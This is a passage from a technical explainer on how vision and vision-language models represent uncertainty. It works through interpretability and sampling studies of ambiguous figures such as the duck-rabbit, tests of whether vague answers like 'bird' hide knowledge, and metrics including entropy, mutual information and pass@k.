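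Next, they froze the rest of the network and trained a second small network, the uncertainty head, to predict how large the direction error would be. Its target was the logarithm of 1 plus the error in degrees. Removing the same feature now raised the prediction by 0.31, which multiplies 1 plus the predicted error by about 1.36. A predicted error of 10 degrees, for example, would rise to about 14.

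| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| The bright-and-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that weaken as the unreliable signal grows | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features that strengthen as the unreliable signal grows | −0.01° | −0.085 |

Removing features that signal a clean event raises the predicted error, and removing features that signal an unreliable one lowers it slightly. All these changes are in the expected direction, and they have the same sign in all four autoencoders. The features therefore pass the test of functionality for the uncertainty head, but not for the direction head.

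The researchers trained the uncertainty head on past errors, and it learned to use signs of event quality, much as an error detector for photographs might learn to use blur. They regard this result as expected and use it as a check on their method. The experiment doesn't show that PolarBERT represented a spread over possible directions. To show that the signal tracks this spread rather than event quality, they would need events of the same quality that differ in how many directions fit the evidence.

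Some evidence suggests that the summary contained more than simple measures of quality. The uncertainty head had an AUROC of 0.925 in separating the events with the largest errors from those with the smallest. A classifier that used five simple measurements, including brightness and the share of unreliable signals, reached 0.787. But no single feature passed the checks as a measure of error, so the additional information was spread over many features.

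Setting another feature to zero raised the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees, but raising it above its normal value also made the direction worse. Taken alone, the first result could mislead a tester into thinking that the feature causes good estimates. The direction head seems to work well only when this feature is near its usual level, and any large change disrupts the summary as a whole. Similarly, if removing a supposed uncertainty feature from a vision model makes its answer vague, the cause can be a damaged embedding. To check for this, a tester should also strengthen the feature and, separately, remove unrelated features that are active equally often.

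## Tracing an ambiguous figure from image to answer

Ambiguous figures are useful for tracing uncertainty through a network because the tester knows in advance which two readings to look for. The standard example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head with two long projections that can be seen as a beak or a pair of ears. Two studies from 2026 traced such figures through the LLaVA family, small open vision-language models that join the CLIP vision encoder to a language model. Both report signs of two readings inside the models, although the models nearly always named one reading or neither in their answers. It is less clear that those signs amount to uncertainty.

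### Earlier tests and the trouble with famous pictures

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 ambiguous figures and measured how likely each of twelve models was to output the label for each reading. Most models clearly preferred one reading. Rotating a figure could change the preference, but changing its brightness or tint usually had little effect. Even when the strongest changes reduced the image to a single colour, most models kept similar preferences, so those preferences must have come from the labels, not the picture. A tester who finds that a model favours "duck" should therefore check what it favours when the image is blank.

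Another problem is that the duck-rabbit is famous, so a model may have learned from its training text what people say about it. Using new figures avoids this. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often repeat their answer to a classic illusion even after someone inverts the feature that causes it, although people easily see the change.

### Fifty new duck-rabbits

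Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) used the famous drawing and new figures in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*. An image generator made 100 pictures meant to look like a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. GPT-5 nano then named the animal five times in each orientation. The researchers kept the 50 pictures that it called a duck (or a similar bird) at least four times in the first orientation and a rabbit at least four times in the second. This check covered only those two orientations and involved no human judges, so it doesn't establish that people find the orientations in between ambiguous.

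Each new figure had matched controls. One control showed a duck and a rabbit side by side in the same style, and erasing either animal gave a picture of the other alone. The side-by-side pictures show what the model does when both animals are actually present.

The researchers asked the models to "List every animal in the image, each in one word" and started each answer with "I see a". They rotated each picture and recorded the next-token probabilities. For the famous drawing, duck-related tokens led in the usual orientation, and a slight turn put rabbit-related tokens ahead. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 44 of the 50 new figures had a clear balance point, an angle at which the bird and rabbit tokens were equally likely. This count ranged from 37 to 44 across nine models, four of them from outside the LLaVA family. The side-by-side controls showed no such reversal.

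The models' support for the two readings therefore changes with the picture. But "duck" and "rabbit" would fill the same place in the sentence, so their probabilities would also trade off in a picture of both animals. We can tell whether the models treat them as alternatives only from how the sentence continues.

### One animal per answer

Takatsuki and colleagues examined whole answers using beam search, which extends several likely continuations in parallel, and kept eight. Another language model sorted these by the animals they named. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, continuations naming more than one animal accounted for only about 10 percent of the eight continuations' total probability at the balance point, and less at other angles. For the side-by-side controls, they accounted for at least 98 percent. The model can therefore list two animals but rarely does so for an ambiguous figure.

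A model that names one animal may still represent the other reading. Suppose "duck" and "rabbit" each have a probability of 0.5 as the next token, and either word is followed by a full stop 90 percent of the time. "I see a duck" and "I see a rabbit" then each have a probability of 0.45, and answers that list both animals share the remaining 0.1. A system that is unsure which animal a single head belongs to should divide its probability roughly this way. The split would show up in repeated sampling but not in any single answer.

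Openly hedged answers, such as "a duck or a rabbit", also seem to have been rare. The sorting rule counts them as naming two animals, so they fall within the same 10 percent. However, the instruction to list animals in one word each discourages hedging. When asked to "Describe this image", most models still named one animal more often than several, but Qwen2-VL-7B usually named none. It did name birds or rabbits when told to list the animals, so its descriptions left the animal unspecified even though the model had registered one.

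### Counting objects

The models may give single answers because they treat the figure as one object with two possible identities. Takatsuki and colleagues asked the five LLaVA models, "How many objects are in the image?" For the ambiguous figures, the models gave "1" a probability of 0.88 to 0.99. For the side-by-side controls, they gave "2" a probability of 0.87 to 0.99.

The models differed on another kind of figure, the raven-bear picture. The background of one animal forms the outline of the other, so it's reasonable to say that both are there.

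| Model | Probability of "1" for the raven-bear | Share of probability on answers naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |

The models that counted one object named one animal. This is suggestive, but it rests on a single picture and five related models.

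The researchers then looked for a causal link using *activation patching*, which involves running a model on two inputs, copying part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and measuring how the output changes. They copied the embedding of one image patch from the side-by-side picture into the run with the ambiguous figure. They then measured how much the score of "2" rose relative to "1" in the counting question, and how much the score of "and" rose relative to a full stop after the first animal. A few patches strongly raised both.

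Takatsuki and colleagues infer that counting and single-animal answers share some machinery. A simpler possibility is that the copied patch, which comes from a picture with two animals, carries the information that a second animal is present. That information would raise the count and prompt a longer list even if the model computed the two separately. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some patches affected the list but hardly changed the count, so counting can't fully explain the effect on the list.

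### Where both readings survive

Takatsuki and colleagues used the logit lens to translate image patch embeddings into words at every layer of the language model. They labelled a patch "bird" or "rabbit" if that word's probability exceeded 0.1 at any layer. The drawing produced patches of both kinds in different parts of the head, and these patches overlapped with the regions the model relied on most when scoring each animal.

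The logit lens can produce words that play no part in the answer, so the researchers also *ablated* the patches, meaning they set the embeddings to zero. Ablating one animal's patches reduced that animal's probability in the answer to almost zero, so each animal's patches are necessary for the corresponding answer. Zeroing an equal number of unrelated patches would test whether general damage caused the drop.

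When the researchers rotated the drawing or placed a red circle on part of it, the difference between the numbers of bird and rabbit patches broadly followed the difference between the final scores. These changes seem to affect the scores by altering the amount of evidence for each animal.

At the position where LLaVA-1.5-7B writes its answer, the scores for both animals rose sharply from about layer 20 of its 32 layers and kept competing until the end. Neither reading disappeared before then. The model chooses between "duck" and "rabbit" when it picks a token, and the rest of the sentence follows from that word.

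### How verbal cues change the answer

Hints in the question also changed the answers. Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" strongly favoured "rabbit". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 for ambiguous figures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 when the picture clearly showed the other animal.

One hypothesis is that the hint makes the model attend more to the rabbit parts of the figure. In attention, each word position produces a *query*, and each image patch produces a *key* and a *value*. The better a query matches a patch's key, the more of that patch's value flows to the word position. The hypothesis is testable because a hint that redirects the model's attention should do so by changing the queries.

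Takatsuki and colleagues expected this and tested it by patching only the queries between a run with a useful hint and one with a useless hint ("It starts with 'x'"). The queries accounted for about 3 percent of the hint's total effect on the difference between the duck and rabbit scores. In other patching experiments, the information moved from the hint to the final word position mainly between layers 15 and 20. The hint seems to act mostly on the choice of word and to change little of what the model takes from the image.

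Arithmetic could explain why such a hint works only on ambiguous figures. Suppose the hint adds 2 to the score for "rabbit", which multiplies the odds by *e*², or about 7.4. A probability of 50 percent then rises to 88 percent, but a probability of 0.1 percent rises to only 0.7 percent. The same hint can therefore decide a balanced case and barely affect a clear one, without the model processing the picture again. On pictures of rabbits, the hint "It starts with 'd'" mostly raised "deer", "dog" and "donkey" instead of "duck".

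A change in the answer after a hint therefore doesn't show that the model's reading of the image has changed. Rotating the image is a better test because it leaves the words unchanged.

### Agate's feature pools

Agate (2026) looked one stage earlier, at the output of the vision encoder, in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*. The study used LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and 83 figures: the 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues, 53 from a newer benchmark called AmbiBench, and a computer-drawn Necker cube. For figures of this kind, the *AmbiBench Metadata* give paired reference answers such as "duck; rabbit", but do not specify how support should divide between the two readings.

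Agate first collected 40 captions for each figure. For 38 of the 83 figures, the captions clearly favoured one reading. For ten others, at least 95 percent of the captions mentioned neither reading, as when the model called a Necker cube a wireframe drawing of a cube. When a second prompt told the model to choose between the two readings of these ten, it always chose one. Agate takes this as evidence that the information was available all along. But a model that must pick one of two words will pick one even if it is guessing, and the answers for the three Necker cubes were split nearly evenly. The answers for the other seven figures favoured one reading by at least 70 to 30, though the wording of the question could account for part of that.

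To look for the readings inside the encoder, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features and chose two groups of features for each type of figure. For the duck-rabbit, the steps were:

1. Generate 26 pictures of ducks and 27 of rabbits, and check by hand that each shows only one animal.
2. Find the features that best separate the two sets, and keep those that also separate them from 10,000 image patches taken from unrelated photographs.
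3. Keep the best 15 duck features and the best 15 rabbit features. These are the two *feature pools*.
4. For each ambiguous figure, compute the average activity of each pool.
5. Count the duck pool as active if its average is above its median on the rabbit pictures, and the rabbit pool as active if its average is above its median on the duck pictures.

Agate found and corrected an error in how an early version of the program handled ties in Step 2. Most features are exactly zero on most pictures, so their values are often tied. The program broke these ties by the order of the rows in the data, which led it to select thousands of features that carried no information. For the duck-rabbit, it produced 9,848 candidate rabbit features and 208 candidate duck features. Agate removed the false candidates by giving tied values the same average rank.

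Both pools were active for 50 (72 percent) of the 69 figures for which Agate had feature pools. Agate concludes that both readings are usually present in the encoder and that the selection between them happens in the language model.

### What 72 percent should be compared with

The threshold makes the result look stronger than it is. Consider an ordinary picture of a duck from the control set. The duck pool is almost certain to pass, because Agate selected its features for responding to ducks. The rabbit pool passes if its activity is above the median for duck pictures, and by definition about half of the duck pictures are above their own median. About half of the unambiguous controls would therefore count as having both readings active. (If many pictures are tied exactly at the median, the share would be lower.)

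Against a baseline of 50 percent, one would expect 34 or 35 of the 69 figures to pass. Fifty is clearly more than that, and independent coin tosses would produce so many well under once in a thousand tries. But the excess is very uneven:

| Type of figure | Both pools active | Share | Chance of at least this many at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 93% | 0.0009 |
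| Young/old woman | 7 of 8 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | 67% | 0.15 |
| Face/vase | 7 of 16 | 44% | 0.77 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.94 |

In the first three groups, 32 of 34 figures passed. In the other three, 18 of 35 (51 percent) passed, almost exactly the rate unambiguous pictures would give. Only the first three types of figure therefore support the claim that both readings are usually present.

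Even for those three, the probabilities in the table are too small, because they are calculated as if the figures were independent. Collections of ambiguous figures contain several versions of the same classic drawing, and if one version passes, its near-copies probably will too.

Style could also explain the perfect score for the duck-rabbit. The control pictures are generated scenes of ponds and fields, while the classic duck-rabbit is a line drawing. If line drawings of any animal activate both pools slightly more than pond scenes do, all 12 would pass even if the encoder had not registered two readings. Takatsuki and colleagues' single-animal pictures would make better controls because they match the style of the figures. Raising the threshold from the median to the 95th percentile would also help, because only about 5 percent of clear pictures would then pass. However, estimating that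 percentile requires far more than 27 pictures.

Agate acknowledges that the study lacks two other controls. One would replace the selected features with random ones. The other, a permutation control, would shuffle the "duck" and "rabbit" labels on the control pictures, select new pools and count how many figures still pass. If about 70 percent did, the original result would mean nothing.

Such controls are practical. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied over 800 pictures of people at work whose gender wasn't visible. They scored each image patch by averaging the 20 closest entries in a list of male and female words, counting one gender as +1 and the other as −1. Shuffling the labels on the words reduced the signal by 98 percent. Ten scenes without people scored close to zero. In a kitchen scene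 with both a man and a woman, the patches on each person had the sign for that person's gender. Equivalent tests for ducks and rabbits would make Agate's result much easier to interpret.

The same study also offers evidence that one reading can fade inside a model. In an average over layers from four models, the male signal in the image patches grew towards the end of the network, while the female signal peaked around the middle to late layers and then fell. For babysitters, the patches could lean female even though the models answered "male" for 72 to 97 percent of the pictures when made to guess. In the duck-rabbit results, the scores for both animals kept rising, but they were measured at the position where the model writes its answer rather than in the image patches, so the two findings are compatible. The pictures also differ, because a duck-rabbit has evidence for two animals while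 a faceless figure lacks evidence about gender.

### What happened when Agate steered the captions

Agate's second experiment used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a network's activity to see whether the output changes to match. The rabbit direction was the average of the 15 rabbit features. Agate added it to every patch at the encoder's output, at six strengths from 0.5 to 16, and generated one caption per figure at each strength. As a fluency check, Agate rejected strengths that made the captions much less probable as text.

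Before steering, 11 of the 12 duck-rabbit captions mentioned a duck. At the highest strength, 4 of 12 mentioned a rabbit (the reported 33 percent). But 2 of 12 already did at the lowest strength, so raising the strength 32-fold added only two. With 12 figures, the true rate at the highest strength could be from about 10 to 65 percent.

Across ten figures with hidden faces, steering towards the face reading raised its share from 30 to 60 percent. Steering towards the background reading left its share unchanged at 50 percent.

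The young/old woman drawing can be seen as a young woman turned away or an old woman in profile. For this drawing, none of the seven steered figures produced a caption that committed to "young" or "old", in either direction or at any strength. The captions did change in other ways, such as by mentioning a dramatic eyelash and a large hair accessory, so Agate concludes that the language model blocks the choice.

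Seven figures are too few to show that this group behaves differently from the duck-rabbits. Zero changed captions out of seven is compatible with a true rate as high as about 35 percent. If four changed captions fell at random among the 19 figures in the two groups, all four would land on duck-rabbits about 13 percent of the time. The repeated failures at other strengths add only a little evidence, because they come from the same seven pictures.

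The captions may also have been a poor measure of the steering's effect. Unlike a duck-rabbit, which has to be described by naming an animal, the woman can be described without giving her age, and Panagopoulou and colleagues had already found that few models mention it. Steering might have changed what the model had registered about age without changing its captions. A better test would be to steer the encoder and then ask the model, "Is this woman young or old?" If the answers shifted, the information had reached the language model and the neutral captions had merely left it out.

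The paper's inconsistent labels obscure this point. The abstract and the steering results call the young/old group "force-balanced", meaning that forced answers split about evenly. Elsewhere, the paper calls the group "force-dominant" and lists four young/old figures among the seven that leaned at least 70 to 30. Only the Necker cubes were balanced, and Agate didn't steer them. If the second label is right, the model favored one age for each of those four drawings when asked, rather than being evenly divided, but its captions didn't mention it.

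The evidence therefore does not establish that one reading wins only in the language model. The duck-rabbit results are partial evidence against that claim, since changing the encoder's output changed some captions. Both studies used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for current frontier models.

### "Duck or rabbit" and "duck and rabbit"

Even if both pools were truly active, this wouldn't settle whether the encoder was uncertain. Suppose an ambiguous figure produces an activity of 1.0 in both the duck pool and the rabbit pool. A clear photograph of a duck beside a rabbit could produce the same activity. The model should give each animal a probability of about 0.5 for the ambiguous figure, but it should be nearly certain of both for the photograph.

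Sahani and Dayan (2003) argued in *Doubly Distributional Population Codes* that existing accounts of how neurons encode uncertainty confused it with multiplicity, the presence of several things at once. They proposed a code that could represent both at the same time.

A weaker possibility is that the encoder registers a beak-like shape and an ear-like shape without relating either to a whole animal. Active features of both kinds would then describe parts of the drawing, and any uncertainty about the animal would arise later, in the language model. Agate's test can't distinguish these cases, partly because it records each pool only as active or inactive and discards its degree of activity.

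Takatsuki and colleagues' results are better evidence of graded uncertainty, at least near the output. The balance of support between duck and rabbit shifts as the picture turns, and the models count one object and rarely list both animals. These results fit a representation of one animal that could be either a duck or a rabbit better than a representation of two animals. They don't show that the vision encoder makes the same distinction.

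### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test needs pictures that vary the evidence for each animal separately from the number of animals. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) produced some of this material for *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*. They generated 300 pictures from mixtures of the text embeddings for "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the share of rabbit running from 30 to 70 percent in five steps. When people chose between the two animals, their "rabbit" answers rose smoothly with the share of rabbit in the mixture.

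A mixture may look like a single strange creature with a beak and long ears, which isn't ambiguous. Hu and colleagues' participants could answer only "duck" or "rabbit", so before using these pictures, the tester should also ask people how many animals they see and whether the picture looks like a hybrid. The tester also has to find the balance point separately for each model, because the eight image classifiers in the study leaned more towards "rabbit" than people did.

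The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Choose mixtures that people see as one animal of uncertain kind.
2. Make side-by-side pictures of a duck and a rabbit in the same style, and adjust the size and contrast of each animal until the two feature pools are as active as they are for the mixtures.
3. Train a linear probe on some of the mixtures to predict the share of people who chose "rabbit", and test it on the rest. Repeat this with shuffled votes and with raw pixels.
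4. Train a second probe to tell mixtures from side-by-side pictures, using only pairs with equal pool activity.
5. Ask the model two separate questions about each picture, "Is there a duck?" and "Is there a rabbit?", and add up the two probabilities of "yes".
6. Strengthen the rabbit features in small steps and repeat the questions, along with one about the number of animals.

Asking about each animal separately keeps "duck" and "rabbit" from competing for the same place in a sentence. The two "yes" probabilities should add up to about 1 for a balanced mixture, if the model is uncertain which one animal it shows, and to about 2 for a picture of a duck beside a rabbit. Testing the model on clear pictures of one animal would show whether its "yes" probabilities are too high in general.

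If the encoder represents graded uncertainty, the first probe should predict the votes on new mixtures, and the second should separate "or" from "and" even when the pools are equally active. Strengthening the rabbit features should then make "rabbit" more likely and "duck" less likely, while the animal count stays at one. If the features only register parts of both animals, the same change should act like adding a rabbit to the image. The probability of "duck" would hardly fall, and the count would move towards two.

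## Testing whether a vague answer reflects uncertainty

Nobody can say which animal a duck-rabbit really shows, but a photographed bird has one right species. A tester who gets the answer "bird" can therefore ask further questions and compare the replies with the truth. The aim is to tell uncertainty about the species apart from the other possible reasons for answering "bird". The procedure has five steps:

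1. Ask for the detail. Replace "What is in this picture?" with "Which species of bird is this?"
2. Require a specific answer many times. Add "Name one species, even if you are unsure", and start a new conversation for each try so that one answer can't influence the next. The replies are *forced specific answers*.
3. Compare these answers with the truth, using photographs of many species.
4. Change the evidence by sharpening or blurring the photograph, covering the parts that identify the species, or swapping in a different bird.
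5. Look for the species inside the network, then alter the activity and check whether the forced answers change.

Only the last step needs access to the network, so outsiders can run the rest on a proprietary model.

A tester should ask for the species in several wordings, because the model may happen to do unusually well or badly on any one of them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested language models' knowledge with 30 variants of each question. Ten variants gave largely the same verdicts as all 30.

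### Doubt about the question

People rarely name things as precisely as they could. Most people who see a samoyed say "dog", not "animal" or "samoyed", and psychologists call this middle level of naming the *basic level*. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two open models name things the same way by asking them to describe the main subject of 28,250 photographs "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level name in 60 percent of its answers and Molmo in 52 percent. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts on the object, the shares fell to 54 and 49 percent.

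Changing the role in the prompt adds no information about the picture, so a shift in the answers suggests that they depend partly on naming habits. The true effect may be smaller than measured, because the expert prompt made the models state their profession first within the same 30-token limit, which may have cut some descriptions short.

A clearer question can also raise accuracy while the image stays the same. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each question to spell out what the person wanted, and people checked the rewrites. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0 to 57.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5 to 56.7, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2 to 43.0.

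These gains overstate the effect of doubt about the question, because the rewrites also describe the picture. "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" became a question that names the video game Genshin Impact and the character who sets the quest, so a model no longer had to recognise the game from the screenshot. To isolate doubt about the question, a rewrite should specify which detail the person wants without adding information about the picture. If the model has already said "bird", the rewrite could be "Which species is this bird?" but not "Which warbler is this?", because that reveals the type of bird.

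Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, come closer to separating the two kinds of doubt. They had GPT-4 turn clear questions into vague ones, so they knew the intended meaning of each. They then trained a model to reply to vague questions with a yes-or-no question, which a simulated user answered. Their larger model scored 31.6 when it answered directly, 33.3 when it was given a caption of the image instead of the exchange, and 37.9 after the exchange. So extra text about the image could explain only about a quarter of the gain, and the rest came from learning what the user meant.

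Models without this training often don't request clarification. GPT-4o requested it on only 44 percent of the vague questions, so a direct answer is poor evidence that the model had no uncertainty about what the user wanted.

Sometimes the image and the question are both clear, but the answer depends on information that neither contains. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) deals with such cases. For example, someone might share a legible photograph of a parking sign and ask "Can I park here?" without mentioning the time. Neither a sharper image nor a more detailed answer about the sign would help.

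In *AQuA* (2026), the model infers the answer from context, lists the options if there are only a few, or asks the user, depending on the degree of ambiguity. A tester can similarly let the model list options, because an answer like "golden-winged or chestnut-sided warbler" identifies two possibilities, while "bird" doesn't show which species the model is considering.

### Why ten "bird" answers have zero entropy

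Semantic entropy can't replace forced answers, because it measures the spread only at the level of detail that the answers happen to use. Ten "bird" answers form a single group, so their entropy is zero. Since every species belongs to exactly one category, the entropy of the species has two parts:

H(species) = H(category) + H(species | category)

The last term is the entropy among the species within a category, averaged over the categories. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three warbler species. The category is certain, so H(category) is 0, but the entropy within the category is 1.03 nats. If the model instead assigns all its probability to one warbler species, both terms are 0. The model can give the same ten "bird" answers in either case, but asking for the species makes the last term measurable.

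### Three models that answer "bird"

Suppose three invented models all answer "bird" when someone asks what is in a picture. A tester collects photographs of 20 species, with equal numbers of each, and gets 100 forced answers per photograph from each model. The sampling temperature is 1, since a lower one would make the spread look narrower. These are the percentages for one golden-winged warbler:

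| Forced answer | Model A, blurred | Model B, blurred | Model B, sharp | Model C, blurred | Model C, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-winged warbler | 90 | 45 | 92 | 10 | 10 |
| Chestnut-sided warbler | 6 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Black-capped chickadee | 4 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| House sparrow | 0 | 5 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| American robin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Model A names the right species in 90 percent of its forced answers, even though the photograph is blurred. A model that calls every small bird a golden-winged warbler would also score well on this photograph, so Model A must be tested on the other 19 species too. If it does as well on those, it had identified the bird but left the species out of its first answer.

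Model B spreads its answers over a few species, and the spread narrows to the right one as the image sharpens, so its vague answer reflected uncertainty. To check that it responds to evidence about the species and not just to image damage, the tester can cover the bird's throat and wing patch in the sharp photograph. This should widen the spread again, while covering an equal area of sky should change little.

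Model C gives the same spread of answers for every bird, however sharp the photograph. It is relying on a *prior*, the answers it would give without the picture, perhaps because sparrows and robins are common in its training text. Over all 20 species it is right 5 percent of the time, which is chance.

The spread on a single photograph can't distinguish Model B from Model C. On the blurred warbler, their entropies are 1.19 and 1.28 nats. The difference is in how much the answers depend on the picture, which a quantity called *mutual information* measures:

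I = H(all answers pooled over the photographs) − average H(answers to one photograph)

Suppose Models A and B each use the 20 names equally often overall, and the spread of their answers has the same shape for every species. The pooled entropy is then log 20, or 3.00 nats. On blurred photographs, the mutual information is 2.60 for Model A and 1.80 for Model B, and sharpening raises Model B's to 2.65. For Model C, the pooled entropy and the average entropy are both 1.28, so the mutual information is 0. In a real test, chance would make Model C's value slightly positive. The tester can estimate that error by shuffling the answers among the photographs and repeating the calculation.

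Mutual information doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A model that always swaps the names of two warblers and gets the other 18 species right would score the maximum of 3.00, despite being confidently wrong about both warblers. The procedure therefore also compares the answers with the true species.

In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models to measure beetles using a scale bar in the photograph, and found behaviour like Model C's. A rule that gives every beetle the same length and width comes within 20 percent of the true value 41 percent of the time. Fifteen of the models did worse, and their answers varied far too little from one beetle to the next. The test took one answer per question, always using the most likely tokens, so it doesn't show how each model's support was spread for a single beetle.

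### Generic answers in the SpeciaRL study

Evidence that a real model can behave like Model A comes from Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*. They gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B the instruction "Classify the image" and asked it to write out its reasoning, followed by a single label or "None". A separate language model then compared each answer with the true label and put it in one of six categories:

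| Category | Score | Example for a golden-winged warbler |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | none | "Blue-winged warbler" |
| Abstain | 1 | "I don't know" |
| Generic | 2 | "Bird" |
| Less specific | 3 | "Warbler" |
| Specific | 4 | "Golden-winged warbler" |
| More specific | 4 | A correct subtype of the label |

*Correctness* is the share of answers that are not wrong. *Specificity* is the average score of those answers, divided by 4. With n for the number of answers, n_W for the number of wrong ones and sᵢ for the score of answer i:

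specificity = (1 / (n − n_W)) · Σ sᵢ / 4, summed over the answers that are not wrong

Suppose a model sees ten warblers and answers "bird" six times, "warbler" twice, the exact species once and a wrong species once. Its specificity is (6 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 4) / (9 × 4) = 0.61, and its correctness is 0.9. Specificity leaves out wrong answers, so a model that guesses a species every time and is right once in a hundred tries has a specificity of 1. Angheben and colleagues therefore combine the two measures in a harmonic mean.

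Two datasets are classed as very fine-grained: one of aircraft, with labels such as "707-320", and one of cars, labeled by brand, model and year. On these images, 74.5 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were generic and only 3.9 percent matched the label. The harmonic mean of its specificity and correctness was 0.69. A model that always answered "aircraft" or "car" would score 0.67, with a specificity of 0.5 and a correctness of 1.

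The instruction to classify the image doesn't specify a level of detail, so some of the vagueness may come from the prompt. Adding "be specific" cut generic answers to 45.6 percent and raised exact ones to 12.5 percent, but wrong answers also rose, from 8.1 to 11.0 percent. A stronger prompt, which ruled out "None" and asked for the finest label possible, raised specificity from 0.56 to 0.78 and lowered correctness from 0.92 to 0.83. This prompt comes close to forcing a specific answer, but the model got only one try per image.

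None of the categories is for answers that give several options, and the judging instructions count such answers as wrong. "Golden-winged or chestnut-sided warbler" therefore ranks below "bird", although it is much more informative. A model that reported its uncertainty this way would look inaccurate.

### One right answer in 64 tries

Angheben and colleagues argue that the model gives generic answers even though it has learned enough to be more precise. To support this, they sampled 64 answers per image and kept the best one. The best answer was exact or more specific for 32.5 percent of the very fine-grained images, compared with 4.0 percent for single answers.

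Luck can produce a result like this. If each try has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that guesses evenly among 20 species (p = 0.05) has a 96 percent chance of naming the right one at least once in 64 tries. Model C would almost certainly pass this test on the golden-winged warbler, because 10 percent of its answers name that species whatever the picture shows.

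Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe the same problem in mathematics. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, an unreliable model solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 tries. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of such comparisons for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 2 to 32 tries, but with 32 tries the even guesser choosing among 20 species would still have an 81 percent chance of success.

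For the aircraft and cars, the calculation has to allow for the many tries that named no specific type. Exact and wrong answers together made up about 12 percent of single answers. If a model named a type in 12 percent of its tries and guessed evenly among 20 candidates each time, it would give at least one exact answer in 64 tries for about 32 percent of images, which is almost the observed figure.

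The model can't have only been guessing in this way, because 0.6 percent of its single answers would then have been exactly right, and 4.0 percent were. It also can't have had a 4 percent chance on every image, because 64 tries would then have succeeded on 93 percent of images. Its chances must have been much better on some images than on others, and the best of 64 answers doesn't show which images it could reliably identify.

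Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter count, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the tries are right. At τ = 0.5, Model A passes on the blurred warbler, while Models B and C fail. When they tested a language model on mathematics problems that differed from its training examples, it passed on 14.9 percent of them at τ = 0.2 but only 1.1 percent at τ = 0.8. To diagnose a vague answer, a tester should keep the whole distribution. Model B's 45 percent for the right species and 30 percent for a look-alike are evidence that it was uncertain, but at τ = 0.5 they count only as a failure.

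### Training on birds and testing on aircraft

The training experiment in the same study is better evidence of hidden knowledge. Angheben and colleagues' method, SpeciaRL, has the model give ten answers to each training photograph and rewards every correct answer that is at least as specific as the best of the ten. If the best is "warbler", then "warbler" earns a reward and "bird" doesn't, but "bird" does earn one when it is the best answer the model gives.

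After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on 3,000 photographs of birds, its rate of exact answers on new bird photographs rose from 23.0 to 92.7 percent. The original model reached only 58.0 percent even when its best of 64 tries was counted. Training had evidently taught the model about bird species, so the improvement doesn't establish what it knew before.

Bird photographs, however, can't teach a model to tell one version of a Boeing 707 from another. These are the percentages for aircraft and cars:

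| | Aircraft, exact | Aircraft, wrong | Cars, exact | Cars, less specific | Cars, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 20.1 | 9.4 |
| Told to be specific | 23.0 | 14.0 | 2.1 | 37.8 | 8.0 |
| After training on birds | 46.5 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 79.4 | 8.2 |
| Original model, best of 64 | 48.9 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 60.6 | 0.3 |

On aircraft, a single answer from the trained model was exactly right almost as often as the best of 64 answers from the original model. Lucky guesses among dozens of possible types can't make single answers right nearly half the time, so the original model must have been able to identify many aircraft that it labeled with a generic name. Its written reasoning sometimes included a more specific label than its final answer.

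Wrong answers about aircraft also tripled, which suggests that some generic answers had reflected real uncertainty. The reward may encourage guessing too. A model that guesses evenly among 20 species has a 40 percent chance of naming the right one at least once in ten answers. If it does, that correct guess becomes the standard, and the answer "warbler" gets no reward.

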